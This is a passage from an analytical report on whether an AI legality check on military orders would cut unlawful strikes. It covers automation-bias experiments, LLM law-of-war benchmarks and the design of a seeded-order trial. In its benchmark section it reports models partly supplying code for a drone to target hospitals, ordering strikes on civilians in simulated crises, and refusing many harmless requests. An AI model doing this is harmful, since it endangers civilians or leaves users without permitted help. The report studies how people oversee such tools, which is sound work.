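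The model counts orders rather than casualties, so an order to commit a massacre counts the same as an order to shell an empty clinic. It also leaves out the harm caused by delaying lawful orders.

### Why officers may miss more without being lax

A fall from 0.7 to 0.2 could happen even if officers are paying as much attention as before, if the check catches the easy cases and leaves them the hard ones.

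Suppose 16 of the 20 unlawful orders are fairly easy to recognise and the other 4 are hard. Without a check, officers stop 13 of the easy orders and 1 of the hard ones, or 14 out of 20 (0.7). The army then installs a check that flags all the easy orders and none of the hard ones. The officers still stop 1 of the 4 unflagged orders, so their h′ is 0.25 even though they are as careful as before.

In this example moral hazard can do little damage, because officers who stopped looking would let through only one more unlawful order. The danger is greater if the orders the check misses are no harder for a human to catch than the rest. Officers would then normally stop 2.8 of those 4 orders, but might stop none if they relied on the check. In the case of Major Ortiz's warehouse, for example, the old map misled the check, but an officer who looked at the drone feed could have seen an ambulance.

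To judge its officers, an army should therefore compare h′ with the share of *the same unflagged orders* that officers without a check would stop, not with h. Measuring that share requires an experiment with a control group.

### False alarms

If the good check also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 lawful orders, officers will see 49 false flags and 16 true ones. That many false flags will tempt officers to click through the warnings, which lowers a.

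If officers stop only a fifth of unflagged orders, the good check becomes harmful once a drops below about 0.83. With these officers, 8 unlawful orders go ahead when a is 0.7. If officers stay alert, a can fall to 0.7 before the check becomes harmful.

Making the check more sensitive can let more unlawful orders go ahead, for the same reason. Suppose a new setting raises c to 0.9 but flags 15 per cent of lawful orders. Officers now see 18 true flags and 147 false ones. If a falls to 0.7 as a result, and h′ is still 0.2, then 7 unlawful orders go ahead instead of 4.8. A supplier's claim that its product catches more breaches is therefore of little use to the army without the false-alarm rate.

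### Would commanders take more legal risks?

Economists use the term risk compensation for the tendency to take more risk when a safety measure lowers the expected harm from doing so. The standard example is car safety regulation. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes and padded instrument panels among the features the US government required in the mid to late 1960s. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers after the rules came in. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he put forward most confidently in a paper of the same year, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He argued that deaths outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

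The parallel with a legality check is uncomfortable because the extra risk would again fall on people other than those taking it. Planners who trust the check might send forward a doubtful target they would once have dropped, assuming the software will reject it if it's unlawful. That would raise k. If AI lets a headquarters produce twice as many orders, k could also rise, because the number of unlawful orders may double even if nobody becomes more reckless.

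Peltzman's evidence for a complete offset has not held up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that other researchers had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths, and that Peltzman had related trends in published fatality data to economic and other variables. Such data don't show how people drove. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found that the safety laws had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting behaviour.

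In the model, k also has to reach about 2.1 before the good check does net harm, provided officers remain alert. Unlike a seat belt, a logged flag can embarrass a commander or bring him to his superiors' attention, so some commanders might propose fewer doubtful orders. If k fell to 0.5, only 2.4 unlawful orders would go ahead even with inattentive officers. The research on cars makes a modest rise in k plausible, but it can't show whether the pressure to raise k or to lower it would be stronger in a headquarters.

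### Why a second safeguard can add less than expected

A legality check is a redundant safeguard, since it does a job officers are already supposed to do. Engineers like redundancy because two independent safeguards that each miss 30 per cent of problems together miss only 9 per cent. But the calculation fails if the safeguards share a weakness or affect each other.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to add more of them. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gave three reasons why extra guards might produce less security, and all three have counterparts in the model:

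- *Common-mode error* is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. If Ortiz's own screen uses the same old map as the check, she is likely to miss the clinic whenever the check does, and h′ will be low however hard she looks.
- *Social shirking* means that each person does less because others are also on duty. It lowers h′ through laxity.
- *Overcompensation* means taking on more danger because the backup makes it seem safe. It raises k.

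Sagan illustrated shirking with a curve that Bunn (2004) challenged in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In Sagan's curve, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, two are 84 per cent effective together, five are only 56 per cent effective, and six are useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every additional guard, which removed the collapse and made five guards about 92 per cent effective. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force quickly gets close to 100 per cent and stays there.

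Bunn's version is more believable, since many sites employ far more than six guards. But he didn't claim to know the true curve either, because no public data showed how strong these effects were. The fall of h′ to 0.2 in the table above is likewise an assumption.

Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected a larger force to be more willing to fight. If a flag likewise emboldens a captain to challenge her colonel, *a* could be much higher than expected from her unaided record, even if *h′* doesn't improve.

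Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism would work under its assumptions, but not that real guards behave that way, which is why Bunn wanted to use data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. He admitted that these data are flawed because guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk. An army that tests officers with fictitious orders will have the same problem.

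### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers have recently published several tests of how language models handle the law of war. None was built to measure c, the share of unlawful orders that a check would flag, so a score from one of them may not be a good estimate of c.

Some evaluations test knowledge of the rules. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military doctrine. The models scored between about 81 and 95 per cent. One question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians and asks what the main constraint is. The correct option more or less recites the rule on proportionality, while the others say that any civilian death is forbidden or that civilians have no protection. A model can answer this correctly and still be unable to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive for a particular target, which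 a commander would need to know.

Others test whether a model refuses a plainly unlawful request. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 such requests, based on the Red Cross's list of 161 customary rules, and found that eight models refused between 88.8 and 100 per cent of them. But the prompts are openly unlawful. In one, the user asks which tactics work best for terrorising the local population into submission, and real officers rarely phrase requests that way. Mavi and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts are too simple to represent real misuse. When they asked for code for a drone that would find hospitals and launch a missile, some models objected but still supplied part of the code. At best, the refusal rates suggest what c might be for manifestly unlawful orders that officers describe honestly.

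Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, also thinks refusal tests are too narrow. He instead ran 90 simulated crises, each with six countries controlled by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30. The share of simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target ranged from 16.7 per cent for Gemini-2.5 to 66.7 per cent for LLaMA-3.1. These figures can make civilian strikes seem more frequent than they were, because a single simulation contains up to 252 choices, and LLaMA-3.1 averaged about 3.5 civilian strikes in each. Half the actions on the menu were military strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. More importantly for a legality check, a model that orders a strike on a refugee camp while playing a general might still flag the same order if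 asked to review it.

The most demanding of these tests has the same limitation. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models draft their own battle plans for 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6's plans respected 92 per cent of the legal constraints, the highest share, while those of Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, respected 31 per cent, the lowest. Llama's share fell to 7.5 per cent when the researchers compressed the model to save memory.

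A high score for drafting lawful plans doesn't show that a model would catch an unlawful plan written by someone else. The scenarios also give the model strong hints. One sample prompt describes a maternity hospital next to the target and tells the model to address proportionality, whereas Ortiz's order would describe the target only as a "warehouse". Li and colleagues did test models with contradictory intelligence, and Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48 when 40 per cent of the tactical data conflicted, but that score measures tactical quality, not legal judgement.

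The types of error are more useful than the headline scores. The strongest models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several objectives competed. Small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. If models make similar errors when checking orders, a strong model would leave officers with the hard cases, so their h′ would be low whether or not they relaxed. A small model on a laptop at the front would miss breaches that any attentive officer could see, so moral hazard could do serious harm there.

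### The closest thing to a value for c

Li and colleagues also ran a small side experiment in which models judged whether plans were lawful, which is much closer to what a check would do. Five models assessed 27 cases, and the researchers compared their answers with those of human experts. Without guidance, the models agreed with the experts 71.1 per cent of the time on average and wrongly judged 20 per cent of the lawful plans unlawful. With checklists written by military lawyers, agreement rose to 88.9 per cent and false alarms fell to 6.2 per cent.

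These percentages fit only one split of the 27 cases, 13 lawful and 14 unlawful, so the AI models must have caught about 63 per cent of the breaches without guidance and 84 per cent with it. In the model, with a at 0.9, k at 1 and inattentive officers (h′ = 0.2), the unguided version would let 7.2 unlawful orders through, which is worse than no check. The version with checklists would let through 4.2. The same software could therefore reduce or increase unlawful acts, depending on the instructions the army's lawyers write for it.

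That comparison is suggestive, but 27 cases are very few. More than half of the plans were unlawful, whereas most real orders are lawful, so false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than the experiment suggests. At the experiment's rates, 980 lawful orders would produce 196 false flags without guidance and about 60 with it.

Other tests suggest that the false-alarm rate could be even higher, and that it depends on details an army might not think to control. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every unlawful request from Mavi and colleagues, but at first it answered only 65.5 per cent of the harmless ones. A system prompt about humanitarian and human rights law raised that to 94.4 per cent. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that four small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt claimed official authority for the user, and that the effect was much weaker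 in German than in French. Telling a check that it is advising a brigade commander might therefore cause more false alarms.

The enemy's identity could matter too. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests for this by describing the same conduct to models twice, with the countries swapped. In one example, about Armenia and Azerbaijan, a model's two answers began almost identically but diverged later in the analysis. A check that works well in exercises against an invented country could have a different c in an actual war.

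Newer models would presumably score higher on most of these tests, but the tests involve a different task, so the scores still wouldn't give a value for c. An army could estimate c by running the check on orders that its own lawyers had already agreed were lawful or unlawful, using only the information that staff had at the time. It would need many unlawful orders to get a useful estimate. If the check flagged 16 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for c would run from about 58 to 92 per cent. That range includes the break-even point for inattentive officers, 71 per cent, so the army still wouldn't know whether the check helped. If it flagged 160 out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 74 and 85 per cent, which is above the break-even point. Few armies will admit to having issued 200 unlawful orders, so their lawyers would have to write hypothetical ones for most of the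 test.

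## Test whether officers stop checking for themselves

An army can estimate c by running the check on test orders, without involving officers. But h′, the share of unflagged unlawful orders that officers still stop, depends on whether they keep looking for problems themselves. Researchers have studied how people use automated aids in simulated cockpits, aircraft identification and strike decisions. None of these experiments tested a legality flag, so the evidence is indirect, and the results conflict.

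### Missing what the aid misses

Of the earlier experiments, the one that psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 comes closest to the case where an AI fails to flag an unlawful order. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Later researchers have counted omission and commission errors in much the same way.

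*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes and miss events, but that the map and gauges were always right.

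The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at the gauges or the map.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it. In the model's terms, h′ fell from 0.97 to 0.59, but the aid's correct prompts more than made up for the loss. That aid missed 6 per cent of events. If a legality check missed a fifth of unlawful orders, a smaller fall in h′ would be enough to cancel its benefit.

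The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but errors were more closely associated with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks. Telling officers a legality check's true error rate may therefore not be enough to keep them checking orders for themselves.

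Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though none of the other five indicators showed a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. So an officer's claim that she always checks for herself is poor evidence that she does.

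Skitka also tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions or displaying the word "verify" beside each one. Students briefed about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. But the briefing didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, and that kind of error matters most when a legality check fails to flag an order.

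If moral hazard is part of the problem, people should check more when they expect to answer for the result. The evidence is mixed. In a 2000 follow-up study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but accountability removed the difference.

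Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect, though pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more. Officers probably resemble these pilots more, since they know they can face a court martial and may gain little from another reminder.

### Following wrong advice

The most direct military evidence on commission errors is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In that survey, people with the least AI background were slightly averse to AI advice. People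 with a little more background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

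To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to identify the aircraft themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds, and in that half the adjusted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

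These figures probably understate how persuasive the AI was, because participants who had already given the AI's wrong answer could not switch to it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, barely better than chance. If both groups did about as well in the later rounds, cadets abandoned a correct answer roughly 11 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about 35 per cent.

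The paper's tables also show that cadets changed their answers, for any reason, 14 per cent of the time and civilians 23 per cent, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the text divides the switches after each type of advice, AI or human, by all rounds with advice instead of only the rounds with that type. For civilians, the text's rates after AI advice (12.1 per cent) and human advice (11.1 per cent) add up to 23.2 per cent, almost exactly the table's figure. The cadets' two rates add up to 12.6 per cent, slightly below the table's 14. If this explanation is right, people switched after AI advice at about twice the rate given in the text, though cadets still switched much less than civilians.

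Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while this description had almost no effect on civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to cadets. Their response to the description seems sensible, but it could cause trouble with a legality check, because an army would presumably tell its officers that the check had been extensively tested.

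Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, were much better at the task and were mostly men.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and calls this algorithm aversion. The figure is hard to interpret because it appears to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which someone kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed, which is not evidence of aversion.

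More importantly, the experiment couldn't measure omission errors. The cadets always had to identify the aircraft before receiving advice, and when no advice came they moved on. They rarely followed bad advice, but that doesn't show they would notice a problem the AI didn't mention.

Advice on a moral question was much more persuasive. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months on command-and-control exercises with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then considered five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (about 4 million deaths).

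Each cadet chose an option, received written advice from a robot or human assistant to minimise total deaths, and then chose again. The robot's advice led 20 of 41 cadets to change their answers (48.8 per cent), and the human's led 10 of 21 to do so (47.6 per cent). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice.

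Cadets moved towards the first piece of advice even after recording their own judgement, although it favoured sacrificing civilians, which a legality check ought to question. However, Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The dilemma also had no agreed right answer, so a change was not necessarily a mistake.

### Rejecting or ignoring the machine

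Israeli personnel were more sceptical. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 of them on a replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

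Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants in a study approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

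A lower approval rate shows that participants trusted the AI less than the human officers, but not that they were better at noticing its mistakes. An officer could reject many of an AI's proposed strikes and still approve the unlawful ones.

The same distrust could also have opposite effects depending on whether a system recommends strikes or warns against them. Distrusting a targeting system makes an officer more cautious, but an officer who distrusts a legality check may dismiss a correct flag. She would also be less likely to rely on the check when it clears a strike.

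In an Australian study, AI labels had no measurable effect on trainee officers' decisions to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 81 trainees to play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or with a harmless camera or phone, and could click the mouse to shoot. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels imitating those of AI vision software. After finding no effect among the first 54 trainees, the researchers darkened and blurred the footage for the other 27, reasoning that the labels would matter more if people couldn't see clearly. The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

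Even correct labels did not measurably improve the trainees' decisions, though there was room for improvement. In one set of clear clips, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that trainees decided correctly 94 per cent of the time when a man in military clothing had a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when he had an oddly shaped camera.

With so few participants, though, the labels could have had a fairly large effect that was not statistically significant. In the blurred version of the same set, the model's estimate for the man with the rifle was 87 per cent with an incorrect label and 70 per cent with no label. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so the difference is probably due to chance. But if chance can produce a gap this large, it could also hide a harmful effect of similar size.

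Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, suggest two other explanations. They had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and people may prefer to rely on their own eyes. Their study came closest to testing legal judgement, because it defined the right decision by humanitarian law and the rules of engagement. But the labels only identified objects, so the trainees still had to decide whether they could lawfully shoot.

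Both kinds of mistake have killed people. When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. In 2003, by contrast, two accidents involving the Patriot air-defence system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

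The Vincennes case complicates Grimal and Pollard's suggestion that a system able to refuse orders might have saved the airliner. If the crew dismissed a correct identification, they might also have dismissed a warning. A block on firing would have been harder to ignore, but a mistaken block could leave a ship defenceless.

### The reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza

Press reports from Gaza suggest that Israeli personnel trusted AI much more in war than in the experiments. The reports concern Lavender, a system that allegedly rated residents for signs that they were militants. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which a reader quoted on Schneier on Security, says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign and that many operators reportedly came to approve its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

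The Israeli military describes Lavender differently, as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, according to Sharma's summary in the Journal of Defence Studies. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, Israeli procedures require several steps to confirm that a target is military, and only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later report in The Washington Post, think the early claims that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

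Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Written procedures don't show what operators did on a busy night, and the reported minimum of 20 seconds doesn't show how long a typical review took.

Even if 20-second reviews were common, automation bias would be only one possible cause. If commanders had decided that a certain rating was enough to approve a target, operators who approved targets quickly may have been following that policy, and warning them about automation bias would change little. It would help to know how long the same operators spent on targets proposed by human analysts. If those reviews also took 20 seconds, the problem would be the approval process rather than excessive trust in AI.

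The Israeli experiments don't refute the reports either. The Schneier on Security reader who quoted the passage about 20-second approvals wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. The participants also faced no real enemy and no backlog of thousands of targets.

### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is probably whether the aid saved people from looking for themselves. Skitka's students were busy with the joystick, so they could leave the gauges to the aid. The Australian trainees had only the footage to watch, and the labels described something they could already see. The West Point cadets had to study each aircraft before any advice arrived. People seem to rely heavily on an aid that replaces their own checking, but less on one that gives advice about something they have just examined.

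Officers could use a legality check in either way. A commander considering a single strike while watching a live drone feed is in much the same position as the Australian trainees. A staff officer who has to approve 60 orders during a night shift is more like one of Skitka's students, and so more likely to miss whatever the check misses.

High stakes made the Israeli participants more wary of AI, but people can respond only to stakes they know about. Major Ortiz thought the clinic she was shelling was a warehouse, so nothing about the order gave her a reason to take extra care.

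Time pressure is harder to assess. Horowitz and Kahn treat it as a well-established cause of automation bias. Some Australian trainees complained that the clips felt too slow, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that the lack of urgency made the trainees rely less on the labels. But the West Point cadets had only seconds to identify each aircraft and still rejected most of the bad advice. The crew of the Vincennes, under far more pressure, rejected good advice. Perhaps pressure makes people stick with whichever answer they reach first, whether their own or the machine's.

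In the Israeli study, better explanations reduced participants' aversion to AI and, according to the abstract, made their evaluations more thoughtful. That is useful if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, an explanation that makes officers as willing to approve its strikes as a human's may remove some healthy suspicion. A more basic limitation is that a legality check can explain only the flags it raises, so officers get no explanation when it misses a breach.

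Missed breaches are also hard for officers to learn from. The Australian trainees lost trust in the labels because they could see the mistakes, but when a legality check misses a breach, nothing appears on the screen. Officers may find out only if someone investigates the strike, so the check could seem flawless for months. That could be dangerous, because a research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

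### A trial with seeded orders

An army could resolve much of this uncertainty with seeded orders, fictitious orders of known legal status that organisers insert into an exercise. Suppose officers each review 60 orders over two days, and eight of the orders are unlawful. The organisers assign the officers at random to three groups:

- *No check.* Officers have the usual maps, drone feeds and intelligence reports, and can call a legal adviser.
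- *Check shown with the order.* Officers have the same material, and any flag appears when they open the order.
- *Own judgement first.* Officers record whether the order should go ahead before they see the check's output, and can then change their answer.

All three groups should receive orders from the same pool. For the two groups with a check, the organisers should script the check's output instead of running the real software, so that they control its mistakes. The scripted check might flag four of the eight unlawful orders and three of the 52 lawful ones. Several lawyers should independently classify every order beforehand, and the organisers should discard any that the lawyers disagree on.

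The main result is how often officers with the AI check catch unlawful orders it failed to flag, compared with how often officers without it catch the same orders. The comparison is fair only if officers can find the evidence. For one planted order, the official map might show a warehouse while the drone feed shows an ambulance. The system should record whether officers open the feed. If officers with the check open it less often, some have stopped looking. If they open it just as often but still approve the order, they are probably overlooking the ambulance or explaining it away.

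The group that judges first would show whether having to commit to an answer keeps officers attentive. It might not, because an officer who knows the check is coming can record "lawful" after two seconds. The organisers could detect this from her first answer and use her final answer to see whether she accepts correct flags. They should also count the lawful orders that officers stop because of false flags.

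The number of officers required depends on how large a change the army wants to detect. Suppose officers working without the AI catch 70 per cent of the unlawful orders that it would miss. The table shows how many independent judgements of such orders each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in that rate, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Share caught with the check | Judgements needed in each group |
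|---|---|
| 65% | about 1,380 |
| 60% | about 360 |
| 55% | about 160 |
| 50% | about 95 |
| 20% | about 15 |

A very small trial would detect a fall from 70 to 20 per cent, like the one in the illustrative model. Detecting a fall to 55 per cent would require about 160 judgements per group, and a fall to 65 per cent would be too small for most armies to detect.

Four judgements by the same officer are not independent, because a careful officer will tend to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one officer's judgements is 0.2, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6. Each group then needs about 260 judgements, which means 65 officers per group and 195 in total. This is achievable, because Kahn and colleagues recruited 236 cadets by offering bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. The organisers should also draw the unflagged orders from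 a larger pool, perhaps 20, so that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of four cases.

A trial of this size can't prove that a check has no effect. If two groups each made 160 independent judgements on unlawful orders and both caught 70 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them would run from a 10-point fall to a 10-point rise.

A fall to 55 per cent would not by itself be a reason to reject the check. Suppose there are 20 unlawful orders, and officers alone would let 6 go ahead. If the check flags 80 per cent of them, and officers stop 90 per cent of the flagged orders and 55 per cent of the rest, only 3.4 would go ahead. If the check flags only half, 5.5 would go ahead, an improvement that would hardly justify installing it.

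The exercise should feel as ordinary as possible, so that officers don't take extra care because they know it is a test. If an ethics committee approves, the organisers could truthfully tell officers that they are studying how headquarters process orders, and reveal the seeded orders afterwards. They should place some of the breaches that the AI misses near the end of the exercise, after a long run of correct flags, and should not tell officers about earlier misses until the exercise is over. They must make sure that no seeded order can reach a real gun crew.

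A larger trial could help identify the cause of any decline. The organisers could take the officers who see the check with the order and tell half of them that reviewers will examine their reasoning even when the check raises no flag. If that half catches more of the breaches the check missed, moral hazard is probably part of the problem, and routine reviews might help. If they don't, the army should try showing officers the check's failures in exercises before threatening them with harsher penalties.

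## Test whether officers still feel responsible and can judge alone

A trial with seeded orders shows how many breaches officers catch over a couple of days, but not whether they still regard the decision as theirs, or how well they could judge without the check after relying on it for two years. Officers could feel less responsible from the first day and recover that feeling as soon as the check was switched off. Their ability to judge would probably take months to weaken, and switching the check off would reveal the loss but not reverse it. Major Ortiz could have one problem without the other. For example, she might feel responsible for every strike she approves but no longer be able to tell which ones are lawful.

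### Shared and displaced responsibility

The classic evidence on diffusion of responsibility comes from an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students sat alone in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One voice, a recording, began to choke and ask for help as though the speaker were having a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62 per cent when they believed one other person could hear, and to 31 per cent when they believed four others could. The students who didn't go for help were not indifferent, and many were visibly shaken when the experimenter came in.

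In another of their experiments, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did so when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Here, the actors' calm was partly to blame because it suggested that nothing was wrong. A clearance could affect Ortiz in both ways, by adding another apparent guardian and by suggesting that there is nothing to worry about. But the other bystanders in these experiments were people, who could have fetched help themselves, and officers may not think of software that way.

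Albert Bandura, another psychologist, distinguished diffusion of responsibility from *displacement*, in which people see their actions as an authority's decision and not their own. Ortiz is sharing the decision with the check if she treats it as one more member of the staff, but she may feel that the army has already decided if she treats it as the army's official view of the law.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, fears that confidence scores and validation procedures will act as a "moral car wash", so that leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as something they did. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, expects nearly the opposite for people who fight alongside autonomous weapons. A company commander can feel the moral weight of a crime that one of her marines commits on his own initiative, and Alexander thinks an operator could feel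 the same about what a machine does. On that view, a conscientious officer might feel responsible even for a strike that the check wrongly cleared. Neither author offers data, so the experiments matter more.

### What orders do to the sense of agency

People like to take credit for good results and avoid blame for bad ones, so asking them whether they caused something is an unreliable way to learn how it felt. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) used an indirect measure instead in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action and its results. When people press a key voluntarily and a tone follows, they judge the gap to be shorter than when something makes their finger move. Psychologists therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

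Caspar had used this measure in a 2016 study of coercion. Volunteers worked in pairs and took turns as agent and victim. In one condition, the agent chose whether to give the victim a painful electric shock in return for extra money. In the other, the experimenter told the agent what to do. In one experiment, agents estimated the gap before the tone at an average of 367 milliseconds when they chose freely and 426 milliseconds when they followed orders. Their brains also responded less strongly to the tone under orders. The researchers took this as a sign that people process the results of their actions less fully when someone else has decided.

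For the 2020 paper, Caspar and colleagues repeated the procedure with soldiers. They first compared 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium with 39 civilian students. Like earlier participants, the students had a weaker sense of agency under orders. The cadets showed no reliable difference between choosing and obeying, because their sense of agency was weaker than the students' even when they chose freely. It made no difference whether the experimenter was a captain in uniform or a scientist in civilian clothes.

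The researchers then tested 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets. The senior cadets had trained for about five years and reached the rank of lieutenant, and the privates had served for a similar time. When choosing freely, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency than the privates. Their sense of agency also appeared stronger than the junior cadets', but that difference was not statistically significant. Under orders, the three groups did not differ significantly. In the brain recordings, however, the senior cadets responded strongly to the tone whether they chose or obeyed, while the privates responded weakly in both conditions.

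Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, which stresses accountability, restores a sense of agency that military hierarchy weakens. They checked whether cadets with a weak sense of agency were dropping out before they became senior, and found that the junior cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. But they compared different people at one point in time instead of following the same people through training. The senior cadets also had master's degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate.

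These results can't show whether a strong sense of agency helps anyone refuse an unlawful order, because almost nobody in the experiments disobeyed. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a later brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even when they did so for someone else's benefit. An officer can apparently do the right thing without a strong sense of agency. An army should therefore measure objections directly rather than assume that a stronger sense of agency will produce them.

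### Acting on AI advice

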